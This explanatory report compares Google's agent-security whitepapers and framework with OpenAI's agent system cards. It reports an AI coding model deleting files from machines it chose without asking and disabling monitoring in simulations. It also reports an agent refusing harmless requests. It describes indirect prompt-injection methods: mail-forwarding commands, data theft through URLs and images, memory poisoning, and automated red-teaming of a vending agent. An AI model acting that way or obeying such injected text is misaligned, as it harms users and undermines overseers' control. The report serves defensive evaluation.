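# Google's agent security whitepapers and OpenAI's product system cards

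## The documents compared and what a system card is for

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions through tools, such as sending email or operating a web browser, to reach its user's goal. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) distinguishes agents from ordinary large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots, which mainly produce content. An agent still contains such a model, but the software around it gives the model instructions and data and carries out the commands it generates. For example, if a user wants to take a train to Leeds, a chatbot gives advice about the journey, while an agent might buy the ticket.

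In 2025, Google and OpenAI both published documents about the risks of the agents they build. Google's documents mainly cover agents and models across its products, while OpenAI's, which it calls system cards, each cover one product. Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to their email might wonder whether Google's general documents would be as useful to them as an account of the specific product.

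### How an email can take over an agent

The comparison centers on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent retrieves, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent carries them out. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) gives an example with Gemini, Google's family of models. A user regularly asks Gemini to summarize and sort unread mail. An attacker who knows this sends the user an email containing a command to forward the user's private messages to the attacker. Gemini retrieves this email along with the other unread messages. If the attack works, Gemini then generates a function call (a machine-readable command to a tool) that forwards the private messages. The attacker doesn't need the user's password, because the agent acts with the user's permissions.

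The weakness lies in how the model receives its input. The software joins the product's standing instructions, the user's request and the retrieved emails into one long prompt, and current models do not perfectly separate instructions, which deserve trust, from data, which do not. A sentence in an email that looks like an order may therefore work as one. (In a *direct* prompt injection, the user types the malicious text. OpenAI usually writes plain "prompt injection" for the indirect kind.)

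Researchers measure the danger by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which an attack makes the system do what the attacker wants. In the Gemini experiments each case combines a user request $x_{user}$, some private data $d_{priv}$ and the attacker's text $x_{adv}$. The model $M$ turns these into an output, and an automatic check $\mathcal{A}$ returns 1 if the output contains the attacker's function call with the private data in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ cases:

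$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{A}\left(M(x_{user}^{(i)}, d_{priv}^{(i)}, x_{adv}),\; d_{priv}^{(i)}\right)$$

The attacker's text has no index $i$ because the same text has to work on every user, and the attacker does not know any user's secret in advance. An ASR of 40% over 500 simulated conversations would mean the same text extracted the private item from 200 of them. Shi and colleagues report the rate for the best text each attack method found, so their figures lean toward the worst case.

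OpenAI reports related quantities under other names. The *Operator System Card* (2025), which covers an agent that used a web browser, gives a "susceptibility" score, where lower is better. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers Operator's successor, gives the share of attacks the model ignored, where higher is better.

These numbers mean little unless the reader knows how hard the attacker tried. In a non-adaptive attack, testers take text that worked on an undefended system and reuse it unchanged. In an adaptive attack, they optimize the text against the defense being tested. If a filter catches every email with the phrase "ignore previous instructions", it will get a perfect score on a non-adaptive test that uses that phrase, but an attacker can evade it by rewording the email. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), which announced the Gemini report,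 warns that defenses tested only on static attacks offer "a false sense of security".

What the testers attacked also matters. Shi and colleagues evaluated the model directly, and they note that Gemini products have further guardrails that affect how often attacks succeed. Users of a product get the model together with the tools, permissions, filters and confirmation steps around it. Suppose two agents share a model, but one can send mail on its own and the other must ask first. A malicious email that makes the first agent leak data makes the second show its user a puzzling request for confirmation. *Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for machine-readable rules for agents, notes that agents built on the same model can behave differently under different operational constraints.

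### Model cards, system cards, whitepapers and frameworks

Three things separate the documents: their subject, their audience and the event that leads someone to publish them.

A model card describes a single trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed publishing a card of one or two pages when a model is released. The card lists the model's version, intended uses, test data and results, with the results broken down by factors such as age or skin type. Eight of the paper's nine authors gave Google addresses. The cards were meant for readers ranging from engineers and policymakers to the people a model affects. Because one model may be used in many products, its card is unlikely to describe the permissions or confirmation steps of any of them.

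Model cards also follow the proposal only loosely in practice, so a document's label is a weak guide to its contents. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) analyzed 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, but only about a fifth covered interpretability, or how well people can understand the model's workings.

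In this report, a system card is a developer's published account of the risks, tests and safeguards of one released system, including parts outside the model. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) introduced the term at Meta, Facebook's owner, in *System Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, where it meant only an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how they use data. They had in mind ranking and recommendation systems, where one model's output feeds the next and a description of any single model explains little of what the user sees. In *System Cards a new resource for understanding how AI systems work*, Meta hoped that both experts and nonexperts would understand the cards. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) applies Meta's idea to security and argues that risk sits at the boundary of the whole system, from data through model to product, so a business that runs AI systems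 cannot rely on model cards alone.

OpenAI emphasizes danger in its system cards. The launch of Operator prompted that product's card, which OpenAI presents as an outline of the safety work it did before release. OpenAI names no particular audience in the card, so prospective customers, journalists and security researchers all get the same text. The text is descriptive, a limitation that *Policy Cards* points out in system cards generally: developers use them to report how they trained or tested a system, but not to set binding rules for how it must behave in operation.

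A security whitepaper like the one Google published in May 2025 covers a whole class of systems. Díaz and colleagues explain how agents work, what can go wrong with them and which principles and defenses should contain the damage. They address "agentic product developers", and Google Cloud also recommends the paper to security practitioners. They present it as part of Google's ongoing effort to share best practices, not as part of a product launch, and promise a fuller paper with more technical detail. In the abstract, Díaz and Olive (2025) call it an "aspirational framework" that reflects current thinking and the direction of Google's efforts, so what it describes need not yet hold in any released product. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Google’s approach to AI Agents* similarly treats the whitepaper as a high-level threat model (a structured account of what could go wrong in a system) and as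 an example of a generic "template".

The Gemini injection report fits none of these types neatly. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, also calls it a white paper, but it reports experiments, whereas the paper by Díaz and colleagues gives advice. It resembles a model card because it is about a family of models, but it covers only one kind of attack. When Google DeepMind published the report, it claimed that Gemini 2.5 was its most secure model family to date.

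A security framework has the widest scope because it covers how an organization should manage the security of all its AI. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is guidance for organizations that build or use AI. Google launched it as a "conceptual framework for secure AI systems" with six elements, which range from extending ordinary security foundations to assessing the business risks around an AI system. According to Google's *Why SAIF?*, the framework is meant for executives and engineers at any organization involved in creating AI models, products or features, and is an external version of the one Google uses internally. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, announced SAIF 2.0 as a response to the risks of autonomous agents.

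### Timeline

- 8 June 2023: Google releases SAIF, as SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023) reported the same day.
- 23 January 2025: OpenAI releases Operator as a research preview for subscribers to its Pro plan in the United States, with OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), and publishes the system card that day.
- 25 February 2025: OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers another agent product, which carries out research on the internet in many steps.
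- May 2025: Google publishes the agent security whitepaper, and on 20 May Google DeepMind introduces the Gemini injection report.
- 23 May 2025: OpenAI (2025) announces that it is replacing the model inside Operator and publishes an addendum to the system card of the new model's family.
- 17 July 2025: OpenAI folds Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent and publishes that product's system card.
- 6 October 2025: Google announces SAIF 2.0, which extends the framework to agents.

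OpenAI's documents follow a product's launch, a change of its model, or its merger into something larger. Most of Google's are not tied to product events like these. The Gemini report comes closest, but it accompanies a generation of models, which Google can build into any number of products.

### Six questions for comparing them

Whether Google's whitepapers can do the job of a system card depends on what a system card is for. The following list is specific to this comparison and is not prescribed by any standard. It is based on what system cards do, mainly the cards for Operator and ChatGPT agent.

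1. *Which product, in which configuration, does the document describe?* A product name is not enough. OpenAI lists ChatGPT agent's tools, among them a visual browser, a terminal with limited network access and connections to outside services such as Google Drive.

2. *What can go wrong in that product?* An agent that can only read web pages has a shorter list of possible accidents than one that can also pay for things.

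3. *What did the developer measure on it?* The answer has to include whether the testers attacked the model alone or the whole product. In the ChatGPT agent card, for instance, OpenAI cautions that one set of injection results covers only the model's behavior and leaves out the rest of its defenses.

4. *Which safeguards are live, and how well do they work?* Companies also write about defenses that they recommend, plan or have tried in a laboratory. Those may be excellent defenses, but they protect nobody until they are switched on.

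5. *What risk remained, and why did the developer release the product anyway?* The risk that is left once the safeguards are in place is the residual risk. OpenAI gave Operator to a limited group first, in part because its outside testers had to avoid causing real harm and so might have missed the worst cases. OpenAI also published a rule that it deploys only models with a risk rating of "medium" or below after mitigation. The ratings cover four categories, such as cybersecurity and persuasion. Prompt injection is not one of them, so the rule does not settle how much of that risk is acceptable.

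6. *What changed after release?* Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI's own statement that "system cards describe safety metrics at launch". Such a snapshot ages as soon as the company swaps the model or lifts a restriction. The Operator addendum of May 2025 is one remedy, and in autumn 2026 the list of documents on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page still mixed new system cards with addenda and updates to older ones.

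A list drawn from system cards will favor system cards, but OpenAI's cards do not necessarily answer every question on it well. OpenAI withholds the details of the attacks its testers used against ChatGPT agent to avoid helping later attackers, so outsiders cannot check part of what it reports. A poor result on the list is also not a flaw in a document written for another purpose.

A document can be good science or good guidance and still leave all or most of these questions unanswered. Shi and colleagues use strong adaptive attacks and define success strictly, so their results are more informative about the model than a test with a fixed set of old attacks would be. But a reader can't work out from those results how often the same attacks would get through the guardrails of a particular Gemini product. The gap is easier to see in the whitepaper, because Díaz and colleagues list "questions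 to consider", such as whether the agent requires the user's confirmation before high-risk or irreversible actions. Any developer ought to ask that, but a customer needs the answer for the agent they are about to use, along with some evidence of how reliably the confirmation step works.

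## What OpenAI's system cards say about its agent products

In the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reports that in tests the agent asked its user for confirmation before acting in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. The card at least partly answers most of the six questions, but it covers biological weapons much more fully than malicious emails.

### ChatGPT agent and its risks

ChatGPT agent runs on a model from the same family as o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. It combines Operator's ability to use websites with the research skills of the earlier deep research product. At launch, OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory, which carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next, and let the agent's terminal download only images, certain datasets and associated information. OpenAI writes that it may revisit both restrictions, so they may have changed by 2026.

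OpenAI names three risks specific to the product. A hidden instruction might hijack the agent, the agent might make a mistake on its own, or the user might ask for something harmful. A hijacked agent could send out data from a connected service or a website where the user has logged in, take an action the user didn't want, or give a wrong answer. OpenAI warns that the damage could be greater than in earlier products because this agent has more tools available at once. For example, an instruction on a web page might tell it to open a file on Google Drive and type the contents into a form on the attacker's site.

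The agent could itself make mistakes, such as buying the wrong product or entering personal details the user didn't expect to share into a form. It should refuse tasks such as gambling, transfers between financial accounts, and research into facts that people reasonably expect to stay private.

The longest part of the card concerns biological weapons. OpenAI treated the launch as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for risks of severe harm. A model meets the High threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that this model could, and calls the rating precautionary. Its earlier models had already come close to the threshold, and it reasoned that a model could cross it through a series of small improvements, none of which looked dramatic on its own.

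### What the tests measured

OpenAI ran four injection tests, all on the model without its monitors and other defenses. In one, the agent read web pages as text, and the pages contained irrelevant instructions or attempts to steal data, which OpenAI had generated synthetically. In the other three, the agent used the visual browser, which shows it pages as a person would see them. Those three tests drew on scenarios from red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

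Two of the visual-browser tests dealt only with data theft. In the "in-context" version, the private data was already in the conversation, such as an address the user had typed earlier. In the "active" version, the agent had to fetch the data before it could leak it.

The table gives the share of cases in which each product behaved correctly, along with two results from other tests in the card. Operator has two columns because OpenAI replaced its original model, which was based on GPT-4o, with one based on o3.

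| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3) | Operator (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored planted instructions, text browser | 99.5% | not given | not given |
| Ignored planted instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Resisted in-context data theft | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Resisted active data theft | 67% | 75% | 58% |
| Asked for confirmation when required | 91.0% | 92.1% | 90.8% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks | 89% | 98% | 92% |

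In the active theft test, the agent failed to resist in a third of the cases, although the top row alone makes the problem look almost solved. The model did worse on this test than on in-context theft, even though active theft requires the agent to complete more steps, which might be expected to make it harder for the attacker. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

The newer product also scored below the o3 version of Operator in four of the five rows that can be compared. OpenAI does not say how many cases the injection tests contained, so it's hard to tell which differences are real. With 100 cases per product, the gap between 67% and 75% would be little more than one standard error and could easily be chance. With 1,000 cases per product, it would be about four standard errors and unlikely to be chance.

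Nor does OpenAI say whether the attacks were adaptive. If they weren't, the scores probably flatter the model.

The confirmation score is recall, the share of cases requiring confirmation in which the agent asked for it. OpenAI considers 91.0% an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. The agent did better on the most serious actions, asking before every financial transaction, every change to editing permissions, and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI also tested it by hand on eight tasks in which it might have shared sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight. This is weak evidence, since an agent that failed 30% of such tasks would still pass all eight about one time in 17.

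These confirmation tests cover ordinary mistakes. OpenAI also counts confirmations as a defense against prompt injection, but it doesn't report recall for agents already misled by a hidden instruction. This case matters to a customer with a hostile email in their inbox, because the attacker will try to make the agent skip the confirmation or word it to look harmless.

### Which safeguards were live, and what risk remained

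Several defenses sit outside the model. OpenAI uses automated monitors and filters that it can update quickly when it learns of a new attack. When the visual browser is in a sensitive place, such as an email or bank account, "watch mode" pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. The terminal may only make GET requests, which fetch a file from a server instead of submitting data to it. OpenAI also limits what the terminal can download, which matters because an attacker could hide stolen data in the address of a file.

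OpenAI does not publish test scores for any of these safeguards. Scores matter less for some of them, such as turning memory off, because an attacker cannot steal from a disabled memory however they word the email. Readers do need measurements for watch mode, which depends on people noticing a bad action while they are watching, and for the injection monitors, which are classifiers that can make mistakes.

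The card reports recalls of 96.0% and 83.8% for two monitors, but both are biology safeguards, and the equivalent figures for injection are missing. The first monitor is a fast classifier that detects whether a conversation concerns biology, and it caught 96.0% of those that did. It passes them to a slower reasoning model, which judges whether a response gives dangerous help. This second monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard test set, which included attacks that had beaten an earlier version. Its precision was 64.7%, so about a third of its alarms were false.

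OpenAI describes outside testing more fully in the biology chapter than it does for prompt injection. In the biology chapter, it names the testers and reports the weaknesses they found. Over four rounds, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks (methods that get past the safeguards on many different requests) that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them. FAR.AI, a research organization, spent 40 hours on the product, found three partial vulnerabilities and warned that relying on monitoring during reasoning and tool use could be a single point of failure. For prompt injection, OpenAI says only that "several organizations focused on cybersecurity testing" attacked the agent. It doesn't name them or report how many attacks worked and what it fixed.

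The discussion of residual risk has the same imbalance. In biology, OpenAI concedes that someone may discover a new universal attack after launch, but explains that it considers the risk acceptable because such attacks are hard to find, it bans people who try, and it has a process for fixing them quickly. It also lists smaller dangers, such as harmful text that briefly appears in the agent's visible working before a filter blocks the answer.

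OpenAI says novices gained no significant help from ChatGPT agent in piecing dangerous information together, but this part of its argument is weaker than it looks. The evidence comes from quizzes about two biological agents. Participants scored 50.5% on the toxin abrin with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it, and on anthrax they scored 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, critics can examine this argument, whereas OpenAI makes no comparable case that the monitors, confirmations and watch mode stop enough of the prompt injection attacks that get past the model.

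The card is of little use for learning about changes after release, because OpenAI wrote it for the launch. The product was already changing during testing. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, reported that partway through its evaluation the agent stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on the affected questions then fell below o3's, according to SecureBio.

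### What OpenAI disclosed about Operator

The January 2025 system card for Operator is much shorter but more informative in places. OpenAI tested the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

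OpenAI estimates that asking the user for confirmation cuts the risk from Operator's everyday mistakes by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. The later ChatGPT agent card reports a similar rate but doesn't count everyday mistakes, so readers can't tell from it how often the agent makes them.

Operator refused 97% of new kinds of harmful agentic tasks, such as buying illicit goods. OpenAI also built it to refuse some legitimate but risky requests, such as banking transactions, and it did so 94% of the time. This caution also led it to refuse some requests needlessly. In a test that includes harmless requests, Operator avoided needless refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o.

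OpenAI tested for prompt injection using 31 scenarios that had worked against earlier versions of the model. Without any mitigation, the model was susceptible to 62% of them. Extra instructions in the prompt reduced this to 47%, and the final model was susceptible to 23%, or about seven scenarios. After a manual review, OpenAI considered only one of these truly concerning, and a separate monitor detected it.

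That monitor watches the screen and pauses Operator when it detects a possible injection. On 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions it had a recall of 99%, missing one borderline case that did not work on Operator. Its precision was 90%, so about one alarm in ten was false. Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are, and in normal use they should be much rarer than in a test set. OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. At that rate, if one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, there would be roughly 34 false alarms for each real one, and a user who got used to dismissing them might dismiss the real one too.

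OpenAI also says that it raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day after red teamers made new discoveries. This is good evidence that the company can respond quickly. It also suggests that the 99% figure measures recall on attacks OpenAI already knows about, and that a new technique may evade the monitor considerably more often until someone notices it.

The ChatGPT agent card improves on Operator's by separating different kinds of data theft, comparing the product with its predecessors on the same tests and reporting the most serious confirmations separately. But it omits the size of the injection test sets and all measurements of the injection monitors, both of which Operator's card included. It therefore contains less evidence about one of the agent's main defenses, even though this agent is more powerful than Operator.

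### From cards for products to cards for models

OpenAI published a separate system card for deep research but documented Operator's new model in an addendum to the o3 and o4-mini system card. The addendum still covers much of what a product card would, because it matches each of the product's risks with safeguards. The safeguards against prompt injection were a more robust model, the screen monitor, confirmations, and watch mode on high-risk sites.

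OpenAI kept the GPT-4o version of the agent in its API, the interface through which other companies build on its models. For a time, customers therefore had to know how they were accessing the agent to tell which document described its model.

In 2026, OpenAI's model cards included some tests that used to appear in product cards. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, has a section on user confirmations while the model operates a computer. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, covers three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI reports that Sol asked for confirmation in 98% of financial transactions, 99% of high-stakes messages and 93% of cases in a general test.

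These scores don't show how any given product will behave, because developers can add their own confirmation rules to those OpenAI supplies in the system message (the model's standing instructions). If a travel company builds a booking agent on Sol and tells it to confirm only purchases over $500, the 98% score is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a $400 ticket.

On 6 August, OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that update, ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex still use the July versions. Readers therefore need the July card for Sol in Codex and the August card for Sol in ChatGPT. OpenAI organized both cards by model and type of risk, and neither has a section on the permissions that Codex or ChatGPT Work gives the model.

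The July card nonetheless describes a risk for Codex users. In simulations of coding work within OpenAI, Sol took actions that a reasonable user would not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring systems, more often than GPT-5.5 did, though OpenAI says the absolute rates remained low. In one real case, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, chose three others without asking, and removed files from those instead. It later reported that some unsaved work might be lost. OpenAI advises people to supervise Sol on long coding-agent tasks.

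OpenAI cautions that results from its own staff's use do not directly measure safety elsewhere. Those results are still more useful for judging a coding agent than a test of whether the model answers questions politely. A model card can evidently contain good evidence about agents, but this one does not explain how each product limits what a mistaken or hijacked model can do.

### Newer tests of prompt injection

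The July card for GPT-5.6 reports two tests in which known attacks reached the model through its tools. In the first, which placed attacks in connectors (links to outside services such as email), Sol scored a perfect 1.000, compared with 0.649 for the older GPT-5.1. The second used stronger attacks on search and function calls, and Sol scored 0.910, Terra 0.946 and Luna 0.897. Because the attacks were already known, even the perfect score doesn't measure resistance to attacks adapted to the model.

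On 3 August OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. GPT-Red learns through self-play. It attacks a defending model, is rewarded when it succeeds and gradually finds better strategies. In the indirect tests, it controls a single message from a third-party tool and tries to make the model do something the user didn't request. These tests come much closer to an adaptive attack than a fixed collection of attacks does.

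TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that the attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. The large difference is consistent with models' difficulty in separating instructions from data.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on a set of indirect injection scenarios against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans did so in 13%. GPT-Red also attacked a real agent, a vending machine called Vendy in OpenAI's office. According to TechRepublic, it got Vendy to lower its prices, sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. The vending machine experiment is in one way the most relevant to customers, because GPT-Red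 attacked a working agent and caused a loss that is easy to understand.

There are two reasons not to read 3.77% as the chance that an attacker will succeed. The first is that GPT-5.6 was tested against GPT-Red after OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to improve the model's defenses. An attacker with a different style might find gaps that GPT-Red never explored. One technique from this work, a fake version of the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against Sol. That is real progress, but against a technique that OpenAI knew about.

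The other reason is that the figure counts attempts, and a real attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance, the probability of at least one success in 20 would be

$$1-(1-0.0377)^{20}\approx 0.54$$

This is a rough illustration, since the attempts are not really independent. An attacker facing a typical scenario would do worse if a few scenarios account for most of the successes, while one who learns from each failure would do better. In a product, the attack would also have to get past any monitors and confirmation steps.

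Three days after adding the GPT-Red results, OpenAI published the card for the new ChatGPT versions of Sol and Luna. In the card's section on prompt injection, OpenAI reports only the connector test, on which the August version of Sol again scored 1.000. The July version had the same score, and the GPT-Red results showed much that the score did not, so users of the August version can take little reassurance from the connector test.

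GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that followed in September 2026, has its own model-level card. OpenAI says Astra is significantly more robust than Sol to jailbreaks, including over longer tasks. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get forbidden help from the model, whereas the user is the victim of an indirect injection, such as an order hidden in an email. Better resistance to jailbreaks is therefore not evidence that Astra will resist indirect injections, although some of the same training may help with both.

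### How far outsiders can check the scores

OpenAI designs most of these tests itself, runs them on its own model and decides which results to publish. The results can still be accurate, and they include an unflattering 67% for active data theft. But a developer's choice of tests can matter more than any dishonesty about the scores. The scenarios in the Operator card, for instance, came from past failures of OpenAI's own models, so they are useful for checking whether those failures have been fixed but may miss attacks that nobody at the company has thought of.

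OpenAI's secrecy about attacks is harder to judge. The company has a sensible reason for it, but readers of the ChatGPT agent card have to take more on trust than that reason requires. OpenAI could publish the number of test cases or a monitor's recall without revealing how any attack works, as it did for Operator.

Comparisons between cards are also risky. ChatGPT agent's 67% and Sol's 3.77% come from different attackers, tasks and counting methods, so they do not show that injection became less common. OpenAI notes that the values for older models in a table come from recent versions of those models and may differ from the values in earlier cards.

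The system cards sometimes change. OpenAI promised to update the GPT-5.6 preview card when the models became generally available, and the GPT-Red results came out almost four weeks after the July card. These additions help readers who know to look for them. A customer who read the card on launch day would have seen the perfect connector score but not the much less reassuring GPT-Red figures.

Outsiders differ over how much they should expect from a system card. thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, called the preview card "a light read" and complained that it lacks much of what Anthropic, a rival developer, includes in its cards. A longer card would not necessarily help someone buying an agent, though, if the extra pages were about the model and not the product. Outsiders can also test a released product themselves. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* describes attacks on Operator that its author carried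 out after paying $200 for a month's access.

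## Principles for securing agents in Google's whitepaper and Secure AI Framework

In Google's agent security whitepaper, Díaz and colleagues explain how agents of any kind can cause harm and what developers should build around the model to limit the damage. The whitepaper contains no scores, unlike OpenAI's cards, which report scores for particular products. Google later included the same ideas in SAIF and in technical advice for programmers.

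### Rogue actions and leaked data

The whitepaper centers on two risks, rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure. A rogue action is anything an agent does that is unintended, harmful or against policy. Sensitive data disclosure is the release of private information to someone who has no right to it. The two often coincide, as when an agent forwards its user's private mail to a stranger.

An agent can take rogue actions without being attacked. In an example from Díaz and colleagues, a user tells an agent to "email Mike about the project update", and the agent picks the wrong Mike. An agent might also misread a button on a complicated website and buy something by accident. An attacker can cause the same kinds of harm deliberately through indirect prompt injection. In every case, the worst outcome depends on what the agent has permission to do, so giving an agent the powers that make it useful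 also increases the harm it can do.

An agent can leak data in ways the user is unlikely to notice. A hidden instruction might tell it to open a web address on an attacker's server that ends in the user's passport number. The server records the addresses visitors request, so the attacker gets the number. The instruction could instead make the agent include an image in its answer, with the stolen data in the image's address. The user's app fetches the image automatically to display it, which sends the data without a click. Software that checks only tool calls would miss this theft because the agent hasn't called a tool to send anything. Díaz and colleagues therefore want the application to check the agent's output before displaying it.

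An agent's memory can also delay the harm. If the agent summarizes a malicious document and stores the hidden instruction as a "fact", the instruction may affect an unrelated conversation later. Google's SAIF page *Focus on Agents* gives the example of a calendar invitation that plants a rule to open the front door when the user says some unrelated word. The user would struggle to connect the open door with the invitation.

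### Human controllers, limited powers, observable actions

Díaz and colleagues propose three principles for developers of agents.

*Agents must have well-defined human controllers.* Every agent needs identifiable users in charge of it, and must reliably tell their instructions apart from everything else it reads. It should ask for explicit confirmation before critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting a lot of data or changing security settings. An agent that works for a team needs its own identity and clear permissions, because otherwise one member might use it to reach another's files.

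*Agent powers must have limitations.* Security engineers have long followed the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions it needs. Díaz and colleagues also want those permissions to change with the task. For example, a general-purpose agent that can delete files should lose that power while it helps with creative writing. Users should be able to see and revoke any authority they give the agent, and the agent must never be able to expand its own permissions.

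*Agent actions and planning must be observable.* Developers should log what the agent read, which tools it used, what it produced and, if possible, its intermediate reasoning. These logs mostly help after something has gone wrong. Developers should also label each available action, for instance as read-only or as one that changes something. Other software can use these labels to decide which actions need a check, which can help prevent problems.

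Díaz and colleagues concede that the hardest requirement to meet is that agents distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted text. They also warn that agents often plan in a loop, reading new material after each step, which gives an attacker another opportunity each time. To address this, they recommend putting limits around the model that hold even when it has been manipulated.

### How a policy engine handles a purchase

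Those limits come from what Google calls policy engines. A policy engine is software outside the model that checks each action before it happens and allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. Díaz and colleagues give a spending limit as an example.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coffee machine. The model compares a few shops, chooses a machine for $320 and generates a call to the purchasing tool. The policy engine intercepts this call before the shop receives an order. It identifies the action as a purchase, reads the price $p$ and applies a fixed rule:

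$$\text{decision}(p)=\begin{cases}\text{allow} & \text{if } p<100\\ \text{ask the user} & \text{if } 100\le p\le 500\\ \text{block} & \text{if } p>500\end{cases}$$

At $320, the user sees a request for confirmation, and the purchase goes ahead only if they approve it. Had the model chosen a machine for $620, the engine would have blocked the purchase outright. (Díaz and colleagues specify only the blocking and asking. That purchases under $100 go through is implied.)

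The engine applies the rule regardless of the model's reasoning. Hidden text on a shop's page might cause the model to attempt a $900 gift card purchase, but the engine would still block it. Developers can test such a rule directly by submitting a price of $501 and checking that the engine blocks it, whereas no equally simple test can show that a language model will always refuse such a purchase.

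Still, an attacker who knows the limits could have the agent buy a $90 gift card ten times, which costs the user the same $900 without triggering a block or a question. A better rule would add up recent purchases. Díaz and colleagues say an engine can consider the agent's previous actions, but someone has to anticipate the trick and write the rule.

The engine must also identify which actions are purchases. This is easy if the agent calls a tool named "purchase item" with a price attached, but harder if it clicks a button in a web browser. Chuvakin (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Google Cloud's newsletter for security executives, explains that Google's engines use "action manifests", which describe an action's security properties, such as its effects and the types of data involved. In his example, a user wants an agent to set up a virtual machine, but an injection makes it try to delete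 every database. The engine uses the manifest to determine what the action would do and blocks it.

Fixed rules work less well for email. Díaz and colleagues suggest one that stops an agent from sending mail outside the organization if it has just processed data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves. An attacker who writes from a new, ordinary-looking address may not trigger this rule. A broader rule against sending mail after reading a document would prevent some thefts, but it would also stop an agent from summarizing a report and sending the summary to a colleague. Both cases involve the same sequence of actions and differ only in context. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that writing rules for a very large set of possible actions is complex and hard to scale.

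### Defenses that depend on a model's judgment

Google's other layer of defense uses AI models to supply some of the missing context. Díaz and colleagues describe three techniques.

In adversarial training, developers show the model many examples of attacks and teach it to ignore or flag the planted instructions. They often also mark the parts of the prompt with delimiters or role labels, so the model can learn to treat the text between certain markers as an email to read. Google DeepMind tested this kind of training in its Gemini injection report.

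A guard model is a separate, usually smaller model that checks what the agent reads or writes for signs of attack. It might detect sentences in an invoice that are phrased as commands to a computer. OpenAI's screen monitor for Operator did a similar job.

In plan analysis, a model estimates how likely the agent's proposed steps are to end badly before the agent takes them. A high estimate can send the plan to a reviewer or make the policy engine apply stricter rules. For example, if the user has asked for a summary of an electricity bill and the plan includes forwarding the inbox to a stranger, the model can detect the mismatch without a rule written for that case.

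According to Díaz and colleagues, new attacks can still succeed against these models, which can also fail unpredictably. They conclude that such defenses are inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions. A model may account for unusual situations that a policy engine can't, but it is less predictable and can still get them wrong.

Continuous testing supports both layers. Regression tests check that old fixes still work, and variant analysis tries altered versions of known attacks. Google also relies on red teams, security reviewers, user feedback and outside researchers who report flaws for a reward. In October 2025, Kotsovinos and Flynn announced a dedicated reward program for AI and said that Google's existing programs had paid over $430,000 for AI-related issues. The payments are evidence that the reporting channel works, but the total doesn't show how many of the flaws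 involved agents.

### Questions without answers

The whitepaper doesn't make clear how much of this Google has built. Díaz and colleagues write that Google "employs" defense in depth and is "implementing" the combination of rules and models. But they call their framework "aspirational" in the paper's abstract, and they say only that a policy "might" enforce the spending limit. They name no Google agent that uses this limit or any other policy from the paper.

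The paper also includes 14 "questions to consider", such as whether the agent acts when its user isn't present to supervise, what stops a malicious instruction in memory from causing lasting harm, and how the application checks links that the agent generates. Díaz and colleagues leave readers to answer these questions about their own systems. If Google had answered them for one of its own agents, the result would have looked much like a system card.

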